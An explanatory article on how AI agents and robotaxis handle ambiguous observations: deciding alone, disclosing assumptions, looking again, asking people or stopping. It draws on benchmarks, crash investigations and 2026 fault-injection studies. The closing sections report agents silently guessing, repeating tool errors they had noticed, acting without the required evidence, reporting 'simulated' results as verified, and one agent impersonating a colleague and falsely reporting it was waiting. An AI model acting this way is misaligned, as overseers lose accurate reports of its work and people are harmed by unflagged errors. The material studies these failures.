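# Ambiguous observations: when an AI agent should decide for itself and when it should ask a person

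## What is an ambiguous observation, and what can an agent do about it?

An AI agent is a computer program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal someone has given it. An ambiguous observation is a sensor reading or tool result that fits two or more states of the world that call for different actions. The agent can try to resolve the ambiguity itself or ask a person, and its designer has to decide when it should do each. That decision affects how quickly the agent works, how often it makes mistakes, and how much the people responsible for it know about what it is doing.

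The definition covers very different machines. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a design framework from Meta, applies much the same description to a program that books flights and to a humanoid robot that tidies a room. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The model cannot open a file or move an arm itself. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that it instead writes text in a prescribed format that names an action, called a tool. A tool may be a web search, a database query or a command to a robot's gripper. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, reads the text, runs the tool and passes back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the agent as the model plus the harness.

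A sensor is a device, such as a camera or a thermometer, that turns something physical into data. An observation is whatever a sensor or tool returns to the agent, such as an image, a number or an error message. Observations are the model's only access to the world. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) says the harness's jobs include deciding what the model sees and how observations return to it. A harness that cuts off a long result or drops a warning can therefore make an unclear observation look clear.

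Suppose a robot arm in a chemistry laboratory has to top up a heated bath with water. Its camera shows a bottle on the bench, but a rack hides half of the label, and the visible half could belong to the word "water" or to the name of a flammable solvent. The robot should pour if the bottle holds water, but pouring solvent could start a fire.

Suppose a manager asks a software agent how many customers in Germany canceled their contracts in October. The agent sends a database a query with two filters, one for the country and one for the month. The database does not recognize the way the agent wrote the country filter, ignores it, and returns 4,812. The result is in the right field and format, with no error message. From this result alone, the agent can't tell whether 4,812 customers canceled in Germany or across all countries.

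Whether an observation is ambiguous depends on how the evidence bears on the decision, even if the agent hasn't noticed a problem. The label and the count are therefore both ambiguous, although the label has a visible gap and the count looks complete. Ambiguity also depends on the task. If the robot only had to photograph the bottle for an inventory, it would do the same thing whether the bottle held water or solvent, so the half-hidden label would not matter. Where the details do matter, unclear observations are common. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Gurari and colleagues on VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. About 38% of the questions had no reliable answer because the picture was blurred or dark, or something was in the way.

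### Where the missing information lies

An agent's options depend on where the missing information is. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) distinguish two cases for a robot that has to pick one object from a table. In the first, the information may exist in the physical world but be outside the robot's current view, because something covers a label, the print is too small at that distance, or the object is beyond the edge of the picture. In the second, the robot may see everything on the table and still not know which object the person wants. In their example, the table holds several boxes of medicine, and the robot can read the name on every box but can't tell from any camera angle which medicine the person came for.

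The laboratory bottle is a case of information in the world that the agent has not yet observed. The robot could ask a chemist to read out the label, but it does not need to, because it can look around the rack itself. In Liu and Yang's trials, a moving camera recovered several such details without any question. The agent needs a person only when it has no means of looking. Wu and colleagues give the example of a closed box in a living room. A robot that can only look, and not touch, cannot report what is inside, but a robot with a suitable gripper could open the box.

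An agent can learn a person's wishes or preferences only from that person, but it doesn't have to ask every time. D'Oro and colleagues treat personalization as the ability to work out what a user wants without asking, for instance from earlier sessions. The information from those sessions still came from the person, and it can go out of date.

Information can also be missing because the source is faulty, as with the database. Repeating the query would return 4,812 again, so the agent needs to check the count another way, such as by running the query without the country filter. If the result is still 4,812, either every customer who left was German or the filter did nothing. This is a consistency check, which tests an observation against other readings, earlier data or a rule that must hold if the observation is correct. The manager asked for the count because they did not know it, but a person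 may still be able to help, perhaps by remembering that the firm has only 900 German customers.

These two papers barely cover faulty sources. Wu and colleagues list reasons for a robot to withhold an answer, but a sensor that returns wrong data is not among them. Liu and Yang set aside cases in which the camera and the user disagree, and they point out that neither need be wrong, since the user may know things about an object's history that its appearance does not show. A faulty source is also harder to respond to. The robot can see that a label is half-covered, which gives it a reason to move its camera, but nothing in the number 4,812 gives the software agent a reason to doubt it.

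### Five responses

Five broad courses are open to an agent in either situation.

| Response | Robot with the half-hidden label | Software agent with the count |
|---|---|---|
| Silent resolution | Assumes water and pours | Reports 4,812 German cancellations |
| Disclosed resolution | Assumes water, pours, and reports that it could read only half the label | Reports 4,812 and adds that it has not confirmed that the country filter worked |
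| Gathering more evidence | Moves the camera or turns the bottle | Repeats the query without the country filter and compares |
| Asking | Asks a chemist what the bottle holds, and waits | Asks whoever runs the database whether the filter took effect, and waits |
| Stopping in a safe state | Leaves the bottle closed and switches off the heater | Reports no figure and changes nothing |

In silent resolution, the agent picks one reading and acts on it without telling anyone there was a choice. For example, an agent told to "clean up" a table of data might delete the incomplete entries without mentioning that the request could mean something else. This is the fastest course if the guess is right. If it is wrong, nobody learns of the problem until the damage shows, and whoever investigates has to reconstruct a decision that was never recorded. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of programming agents, calls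 this "Silent Failure" and reports that it is the most common failure when the agent has only one turn to respond.

In disclosed resolution, the agent also reports its choice and the reasons for it, so that a person can correct it. This takes a little of that person's attention. How useful the report is depends on when it arrives. A manager who reads the caveat can have the count redone, but telling a chemist about the label after the pour is too late. Models differ considerably in how readily they disclose. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that GPT and Claude models, except for the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled the gap without saying so. The paper suggests that a traveler who relies on public transport might book a room based on such a plan before discovering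 that it assumes a car.

Gathering more evidence takes time and computation, and a robot that moves things around may knock them over. In return, the agent may find the answer without interrupting anyone. However, nobody else learns there was a problem unless the agent reports it. This hardly matters for one label, but if the database has been dropping filters for months, an agent can work around the fault every day while the engineers who could repair it never hear of it.

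Asking means making a clarification request, a question to a person whose answer the agent's next action depends on. The person learns of the problem before the agent acts, but is interrupted, and the agent has to wait, which may take a long time if nobody is at the desk. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The approved reply says that the label is hard to make out and asks for the name of the medication. Guessing that it looks like ibuprofen counts as a violation, and so does replying only "I can't answer that." The example comes from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI updated in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A question also has to be specific enough for someone to answer. *ClarEval* counts it as a failure when an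 agent senses a problem but asks only for "more details" without naming the detail it lacks.

When an agent stops, the task goes unfinished, at least for a time. Researchers say a system abstains when it declines to answer or act because the evidence is inconclusive. Wu and colleagues describe an elderly person who asks a household robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has not been in the bathroom. If it replies that the floor is dry, the person may slip, so it should withhold the answer. For agents that act as well as talk, the hard part is finding a safe state to stop in. If a robot arm freezes while tilting an open bottle, the bottle keeps pouring, and a program that halts between two linked changes to a database can leave the records inconsistent. People usually notice that work has stopped, but they learn the reason only if the agent reports it.

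### Why "autonomous or interactive" is not a two-way choice

The silent guess, the disclosed guess and the second look could all be called "autonomous", but they differ in where the deciding information comes from and whether anyone learns that there was something to decide. A silent guess and a disclosed guess rest on the same evidence, but only the disclosed guess gives a person the chance to object. A second look brings in new evidence, but it can go unnoticed just as a silent guess does.

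Agents can also combine the responses. In Liu and Yang's design, the model chooses at each step whether to observe again, ask the user or commit to an object, and it may observe again after the user answers. Song and colleagues record whether an agent asks before its first answer, after it, at both points or never. An agent that delivers a draft and then asks about it has both decided for itself and asked a person. OpenAI's guidance on instructions found in tool results, such as a note in a project folder, also combines several responses. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. It should ask when an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, and otherwise proceed on its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says more broadly that it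 expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

Whether an agent asks a person also depends on its harness, which must provide a way to do so. Song and colleagues, for example, included a tool for asking the user. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, found that how often they asked varied substantially between harnesses.

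### Ambiguous observations and ambiguous instructions

An ambiguous instruction leaves open what the person wants. "Bring me the cup" is ambiguous in a room with three cups. A perfect view of the world would resolve an ambiguous observation, such as what the bottle holds or how many German customers left, but it wouldn't show which cup the person wants. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) counts an instruction to a robot as ambiguous when vagueness or a lack of information forces the robot into "hazardous guesswork" or a request for clarification. This definition suits instructions, but it leaves out the option of looking again, which an unclear observation often requires.

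Much of the published evidence, including the findings above from *ClarEval*, *AgentHabit* and *AM-Bench*, concerns gaps or vagueness in the user's instructions. *VagueBench* (2026) gives household agents vaguer versions of their orders and finds that they keep the outline of the task but get critical details wrong. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' replies to queries with gaps by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing. D'Oro and colleagues treat disambiguation as clarifying the user's goal. Only the highest of their five levels has the agent ask because the world has changed, as when an airline's website is down and the agent asks which other airline would do. Even then, the observation is clear, and the agent asks because it doesn't know the user's preference.

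These results need care when the observation is the unclear part. In a test of unclear instructions, the person asked normally knows the answer. *AM-Bench* estimates that clarification would raise success by 15.3 percentage points on tasks with an underspecified goal, but this assumes that someone can supply the missing information. A chemist who is away from the bench may know no more about the bottle than the robot does. Tests of instructions can also treat exploration as a problem. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from the written task and lists as a limitation that agents can sometimes recover them by exploring, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. A test of observations would include this kind of exploration among the skills it measures.

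Wu and colleagues offer some direct evidence that a model can cope well with an incomplete view and badly with an unclear request. They paired 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer with 1,636 that it could answer. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.79% of the questions it should have declined, while people declined 91.17%. The model declined 86.30% of the questions about information the video did not contain, but only 4.40% of those where it was unclear which object was meant. For GPT-4o, the figures were 73.47% and 5.86%. These are older models on one benchmark, so the exact rates will be out of date. The categories also do not include a camera that returns a false picture, so the scores do not show how a model would handle a count like 4,812.

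## What have robotaxi failures shown about deciding alone and asking?

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, meet ambiguous observations on public roads, and many can ask a distant person for help. Regulators and accident investigators often publish accounts of the observations that robotaxis handle badly, and three American cases are especially well documented. In San Francisco in 2023, a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise misjudged a collision and acted on its own conclusion. In the same city in 2025, cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, waited too long for answers to their questions. In Austin, Texas, in 2026, a Waymo car asked a sensible question and got a wrong answer.

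### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a distant person gives a driverless car information or advice, such as whether a road is closed or how to get around a parked truck. The car's software keeps steering and braking, and it decides whether to follow the advice. In remote driving, the distant person works the controls. Most companies say they don't do this, but Tesla lets its staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

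Much of the public information comes from a US Senate inquiry. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote workers. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarizes the replies, which the office also published in full. In Waymo's reply, published with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, described what happens when a car wants help:

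1. The car meets a situation in which more context might be useful and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free worker with training for that kind of question.
3. The car stays in charge of the driving and keeps trying to settle the question itself. McNamara wrote that it usually succeeds before the worker replies.
4. If the worker does reply, the car uses or rejects the advice, and the worker returns to the pool.

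The workers don't watch the cars between requests, so a car that doesn't detect a need for advice normally won't get any. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 cars. About half of the workers are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan.

### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2, 2023

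An empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the next few seconds from two reports Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent.

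The Cruise car started braking just before it struck the woman at 18.6 miles per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her about a quarter of a second later, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. By then its collision detection software had classed the impact as a side collision. Cruise later explained that the car should have made an emergency stop, but this classification led it to pull over instead. It set off again one-twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

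The mistake began with the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to Exponent's report, as quoted by The Autopian, the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg just before the impact because the car blocked its view of her body. The leg was bent out toward the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. A map error also contributed to the decision to move, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

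Other evidence pointed to a person under the car. The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and one of its cameras had captured the Nissan hitting her. It had braked because something was in the road directly ahead. After the impact, the wide-angle camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify them as part of a person. At 3.8 seconds after the impact, the left front wheel spun at perhaps 20 miles per hour because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated the wheel slip as a fault and stopped the car at 8.8 seconds, still without identifying a person. Without that fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

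The lidar data thus fitted a person either beside the car or in front of it, and the two possibilities called for opposite actions. The car settled on one without flagging the ambiguity. Checking the lidar data against the side camera might have exposed the error, although such checks have limits.

The car asked nobody before it moved. It sent a three-second clip of the collision to remote-assistance contractors at a center in Arizona. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. According to Koopman, the Quinn Emanuel report describes the contractors seeing the woman on the hood and hearing the bumps. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

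Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a remote worker before moving again. Such a rule would have worked even though the software misidentified the collision as a side impact, because the rule depends only on whether a collision has occurred. An instruction to ask when uncertain would probably have failed, since the software registered no uncertainty.

Cruise was slow to learn what the contractors knew. Its incident team first rated the crash as minor, based on information from the remote assistance center, and raised the rating two hours later. A message stating plainly that the car had driven forward with the woman beneath it appeared at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day. Cruise played or tried to play a video of it at the meetings, but its staff did not mention the dragging, and connection problems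 probably kept some officials from seeing it. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In its closing record, *ODI Resume* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, quotes Cruise as stating that a car with the new software would have remained stationary on October 2. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased business operations and none of its driverless software was in use on public roads.

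### Waymo, San Francisco, December 20, 2025

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights along major streets. Waymo published its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car would also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was making the safest choice. A second opinion is reasonable at a dark light because the camera might have missed a lit lamp, or a police officer might be directing traffic by hand, as officers were at some intersections that day.

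Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on Saturday, but the power failure led many of them to ask for help at the same time. Requests arrived faster than workers could handle them, and some cars waited in the street for answers. Waymo acknowledged that the delays added to the congestion. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* described hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocking emergency vehicles, though Waymo's account does not include that number. The company eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

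Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith considered three possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The phone network might have failed, the cars might have rejected everything the workers suggested, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. The backlog Waymo later described fits a queueing problem, but too few workers would also produce a backlog. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car can't use an answer until the car in front has had its answer too, so the order of the replies matters as well as their speed.

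Afterward, Waymo began sending its whole fleet information about regional power failures so that the cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company said it had added the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger scale. It also promised better emergency planning with the city.

This update moves decisions from people to the car. Previously, a worker might have looked at camera images from an intersection before the car crossed it. Now the car is told that the power is out across the whole district, which gives it more grounds to decide for itself at each intersection. A person or data feed still has to supply that information, but only once for many cars.

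Fewer cars have to wait, but when an officer is waving traffic through an intersection, the car may have to notice the officer without a person's help. A mistake in the outage information could also mislead every car in the district at once, whereas a worker's mistake about one intersection affects one car. Waymo has not published figures on how often the cars still request help at dark signals, so it is unclear how much has changed.

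### Why stopping is not always safe on a road

A driverless vehicle needs something safe to do if no answer comes. Engineers call the stable stop it is supposed to reach when it can't continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this name overstates how safe the stop is. The standard that defines the term requires only a stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be small.

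The two San Francisco cases show that whether a robotaxi should stay stopped depends on the circumstances. The Cruise car had already stopped when it moved again to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging the woman and injuring her further. During the power failure, Waymo cars stayed stopped where they blocked ambulances and other traffic. A rule to always stop would have prevented some of the woman's injuries but made the traffic jams worse.

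Companies therefore plan for more than just stopping the vehicle. Interiano wrote that if no one answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck will make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. If a remote worker can't resolve a situation, Motional's cars stay stopped, and the company may send someone to the spot. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had not used the tool outside training.

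A stop can also make work for people who never agreed to help. School Bus Fleet reported that an Austin police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a system pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that relies on a person to step in.

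Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars could have encouraged engineers to have the cars leave the lane quickly after a crash, though the investigation reports do not confirm this. McNamara told the Senate inquiry that Waymo's cars are also designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without a worker's confirmation, although an alert should reach a worker in about 100 milliseconds. Preventing a repeat of the Cruise accident would then depend mainly on whether the car could tell that someone was underneath it.

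### Waymo, Austin, January 12, 2026

At about 7:55 on a clear Monday morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

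The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, described the sequence of events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and no crash occurred.

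The car did much of what a designer might want. It stopped, identified the fact its next action depended on and asked a person a specific question, which required only looking for flashing lights and stop arms. The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the worker answered wrongly. Markey's office has asked whether a slow connection gave the worker outdated images and whether the worker had a US driver's license. Waymo's use of overseas staff cannot explain this case, because the worker was in Michigan.

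Markey's office also cited the incident as evidence against the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The criticism has merit, but the assurances mostly concern a different kind of advice. In Waymo's examples, a worker suggests a path, which the car can check against its sensor data, and the car refuses or waits if a cyclist is in the way. In Austin, the worker supplied a fact that determined which traffic rule applied. The car had asked because it could not settle the matter itself, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. The road ahead may also have been clear, in which case a check for collisions would have found no reason to stop.

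The bus was going to fold its stop arms and leave, so the car could have kept watching until that happened, whatever the worker said. The delay would have held up only a few drivers, who were legally required to wait anyway.

In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars had already passed stopped school buses without asking anyone. In a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced one cause to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a bus could wrongly conclude that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions connected with this fault. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the January incident on East Oltorf Street, in which a car passed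 a stopped school bus after asking.

Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites a letter in which the school district listed 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

Both federal agencies are still investigating the incidents. The NTSB released its preliminary account on March 3, 2026, and was still investigating in November. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. It will include nonbinding safety recommendations.

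On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to review whether the 2025 software update fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and replaces the agency's earlier investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which examined the filing, reports that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. As of mid-November, NHTSA had not found that the update failed, though the query could lead to another recall. NHTSA has also not published how many of the later incidents involved a remote worker's answer, so outsiders cannot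 tell whether the January case was typical.

### What would have prevented each failure?

The three failures had different causes, and a remedy for one would not necessarily have helped with the others.

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | Waymo, Austin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car ask before acting? | No | Yes, in some cases | Yes |
| Would faster answers have helped? | No, because the car did not wait for one | Yes | Probably not |
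| Would more accurate answers have helped? | No | Waymo reported no problem with accuracy | Yes |
| What might have prevented the harm? | Staying still after any collision until a person had looked | Fewer questions, more workers or a better queue | Staying stopped until the bus folded its stop arms |

Some of these remedies conflict. Requiring a person's approval before a car can move after every minor bump sends more requests to remote workers and makes a backlog more likely on a busy day. Having a second worker check each answer would catch some errors like the one in Austin, but it would take up more staff time. Giving cars more authority at dark intersections shortens the queue but relies more on the cars' own judgment, which failed in the Cruise case.

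The harm from waiting also differs between the cases. The Cruise car could have stayed put for a few seconds with little harm to anyone, and the car in Austin could have waited for the bus to leave. At a dark intersection during a citywide power failure, every minute of waiting made the jam worse. A car that asks for help therefore also needs a rule for what to do until the answer arrives, and the right rule depends on where the car has stopped.

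### How often do robotaxis ask, and how quickly do people answer?

We can't tell from these three incidents whether deciding alone is more dangerous than asking. They became public because something went wrong. There is no comparable public record of the many times a car judged a situation correctly by itself, or asked and got a good answer. The cases also involve two companies and different versions of their software, so they differ in many ways besides whether the car asked.

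Differences in how cities detect failures further distort the record. Koopman notes that most of the school bus reports come from Austin because buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Atlanta has reported six violations, but reports there depend on someone happening to see the car. A city with no reports may have had violations that nobody noticed.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is also difficult. Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and a survey cited by School Bus Fleet estimated 39.3 million illegal passes of school buses in a year. Koopman's rough calculation suggests that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. A firm comparison would require knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus, and Waymo has not published its figure.

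The Senate inquiry asked each company how often its vehicles requested help and how often a person's input changed what the vehicle did. All seven declined to give the frequency. Waymo called the data a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, since the cars resolve most of them before a worker replies. That is a fair objection to the raw count, but it doesn't apply to the share of requests in which a person's input changed the car's plan, which Waymo also withheld.

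A few published numbers give a rough idea of how much remote help robotaxis get. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride gets at most 106 seconds of staff time. The actual figure must be lower because workers also wait between requests and do other tasks, such as checking whether a car is clean. Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. The kinds of questions changed, but these percentages don't show how many there were. The Senate inquiry's opening letter, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, repeats a 2021 claim by an anonymous former Waymo operator of having to intervene about 30 times a day, but this is one person's recollection of much older software.

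Response times are only slightly better documented. The inquiry asked how long it takes a person to begin dealing with a car's request, but most figures in its report cover only signal travel time. One-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds from Motional's cars to its workers. Waymo gave medians of 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

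These delays are short compared with the time a person needs to look at a scene and answer, and they don't include time the request spends in a queue. Waymo gave an average of "a matter of seconds" for the whole exchange. An average can stay that low even if answers take many minutes in rare emergencies, which is when the December 20 delays occurred. None of the companies has published how long its slowest requests take, or how often its workers give a wrong answer.

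## Do agents notice when a tool result is wrong or unclear?

Agents built on language models can fail to notice that a tool has returned something wrong or incomplete, much as the Cruise car's software registered no uncertainty. Before a person can correct the mistake, the agent has to notice the problem, change what it does next in response, and tell someone. It can fail at any of these steps. For example, an agent may work out in its written reasoning that a number is wrong and then report that number anyway.

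Six studies from 2026 examined these steps. Five used fault injection, in which researchers corrupt or withhold a tool's results and watch what the agent does. Because the researchers know the correct result, they can tell when a fault has misled the agent. They also choose how often the tools fail, so their percentages measure how agents respond to faults, not how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use.

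### Noticing a problem

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. A layer of code between the agent and its tools caused a single fault during the task, and later calls worked normally. Three kinds of fault produced an error message, because the tool timed out, was unavailable or rejected a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list missing an item. The count of 4,812 canceled contracts would belong to this kind.

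Another language model, which wasn't told whether there was a fault, read the tool's result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The rate was between 91% and 92% for each of the three kinds of error message, even though they call for different remedies. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result. To catch a wrong value, an agent has to check it for consistency, for instance by checking that a car's fuel level doesn't exceed the size of its tank.

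Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. The 58.8% would be hard to interpret without this figure, because an agent that reported a problem with every result would score 100% without being able to tell good results from bad. As a rough correction, if agents raised false alarms in 26.8% of trials whatever the tool returned, they would need to recognize only about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the explicit errors to produce the rates in the study. An agent that asked a person each time it reported a problem would interrupt someone over roughly a quarter of the good results.

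All these rates are approximate. There were only 24 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for wrong values is wide, from 45.7% to 71.2%. The judging model's judgments matched a human reader's on 86% of a sample of 92 trials. An agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing.

### Letting the problem change the action

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models relied on bad tool results. They corrupted the output of a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code to do arithmetic. In the main test, the errors were plausible. For example, search results might name a former German chancellor as the current one.

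The adoption rate is how often the agent repeats the planted error in its final answer when a tool has returned that error. Adoption can be excusable, since people give agents tools to look up things the model doesn't know. The override rate therefore counts only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading doctored search results.

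| Tool and task | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, factual questions | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model, document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code tool, arithmetic | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Obvious errors misled the agents less often. When the search results gave an answer to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the agents adopted it only 12.6% of the time. On sums that the models could do unaided, they adopted about half of the wrong results that had the correct sign, but only 15.5% of those with the sign reversed.

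Larger models were generally harder to mislead, though not with every tool. Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6). Adoption ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override from 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model answered each question only once with the corrupted tool, so the differences are too small to rank the models.

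Some agents noticed the error and repeated it anyway. Two Qwen models make their full reasoning available. In the arithmetic runs where they gave the corrupted answer, their final reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time, and it contained the correct answer 73.0% and 64.2% of the time. The correct-answer figures are stronger evidence that the models noticed the error, because the conflict figures also count remarks about rounding or formatting and may be too high.

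For three models, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could also tell almost perfectly whether the code tool had returned a correct or a corrupted number. This doesn't prove that the models recognized the error, because a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

Agents also act when decisive information is missing. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied actions with consequences, such as issuing refunds. Before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent should confirm that the charge is a duplicate and still qualifies for a refund. The researchers took 43 tasks that called for similar checks and made one decisive record unavailable, which left it unclear whether the action was allowed. Agents running on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in 46.5% to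 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record, although the logs don't prove that it noticed the record was missing.

A wider test in the same paper, with ten combinations of model and harness, suggests that agents often act too soon. On tasks that called for a single action, agents acted before they had all the required evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where they attempted an action. When agents gathered all the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93.2% of the time.

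The agents were better at judging evidence than at using it in the middle of a task. When Lin and colleagues supplied all the evidence and a proposed action for 100 tasks, three combinations judged the action correctly 95% to 99% of the time, but they completed only 28% to 52% of the same tasks. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because completing a task also required working out the action. In a closer comparison, the agents received the proposed action in both versions but had to find the evidence themselves in one. Seven combinations did 5 to 22 points worse when they had to find the evidence, and an eighth did better. Answers in an invalid format accounted for some of the gap.

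Contradicting evidence can also turn up after an agent has settled on a belief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. The agents did not use this evidence in 88% of those runs. In 41, an agent received it and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

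An agent or tool flagged an error in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the system made a new plan that kept the mistaken belief behind the old one. The paper's opening example, from a separate run, shows how this can affect a request to a person. An agent needed information from a simulated colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

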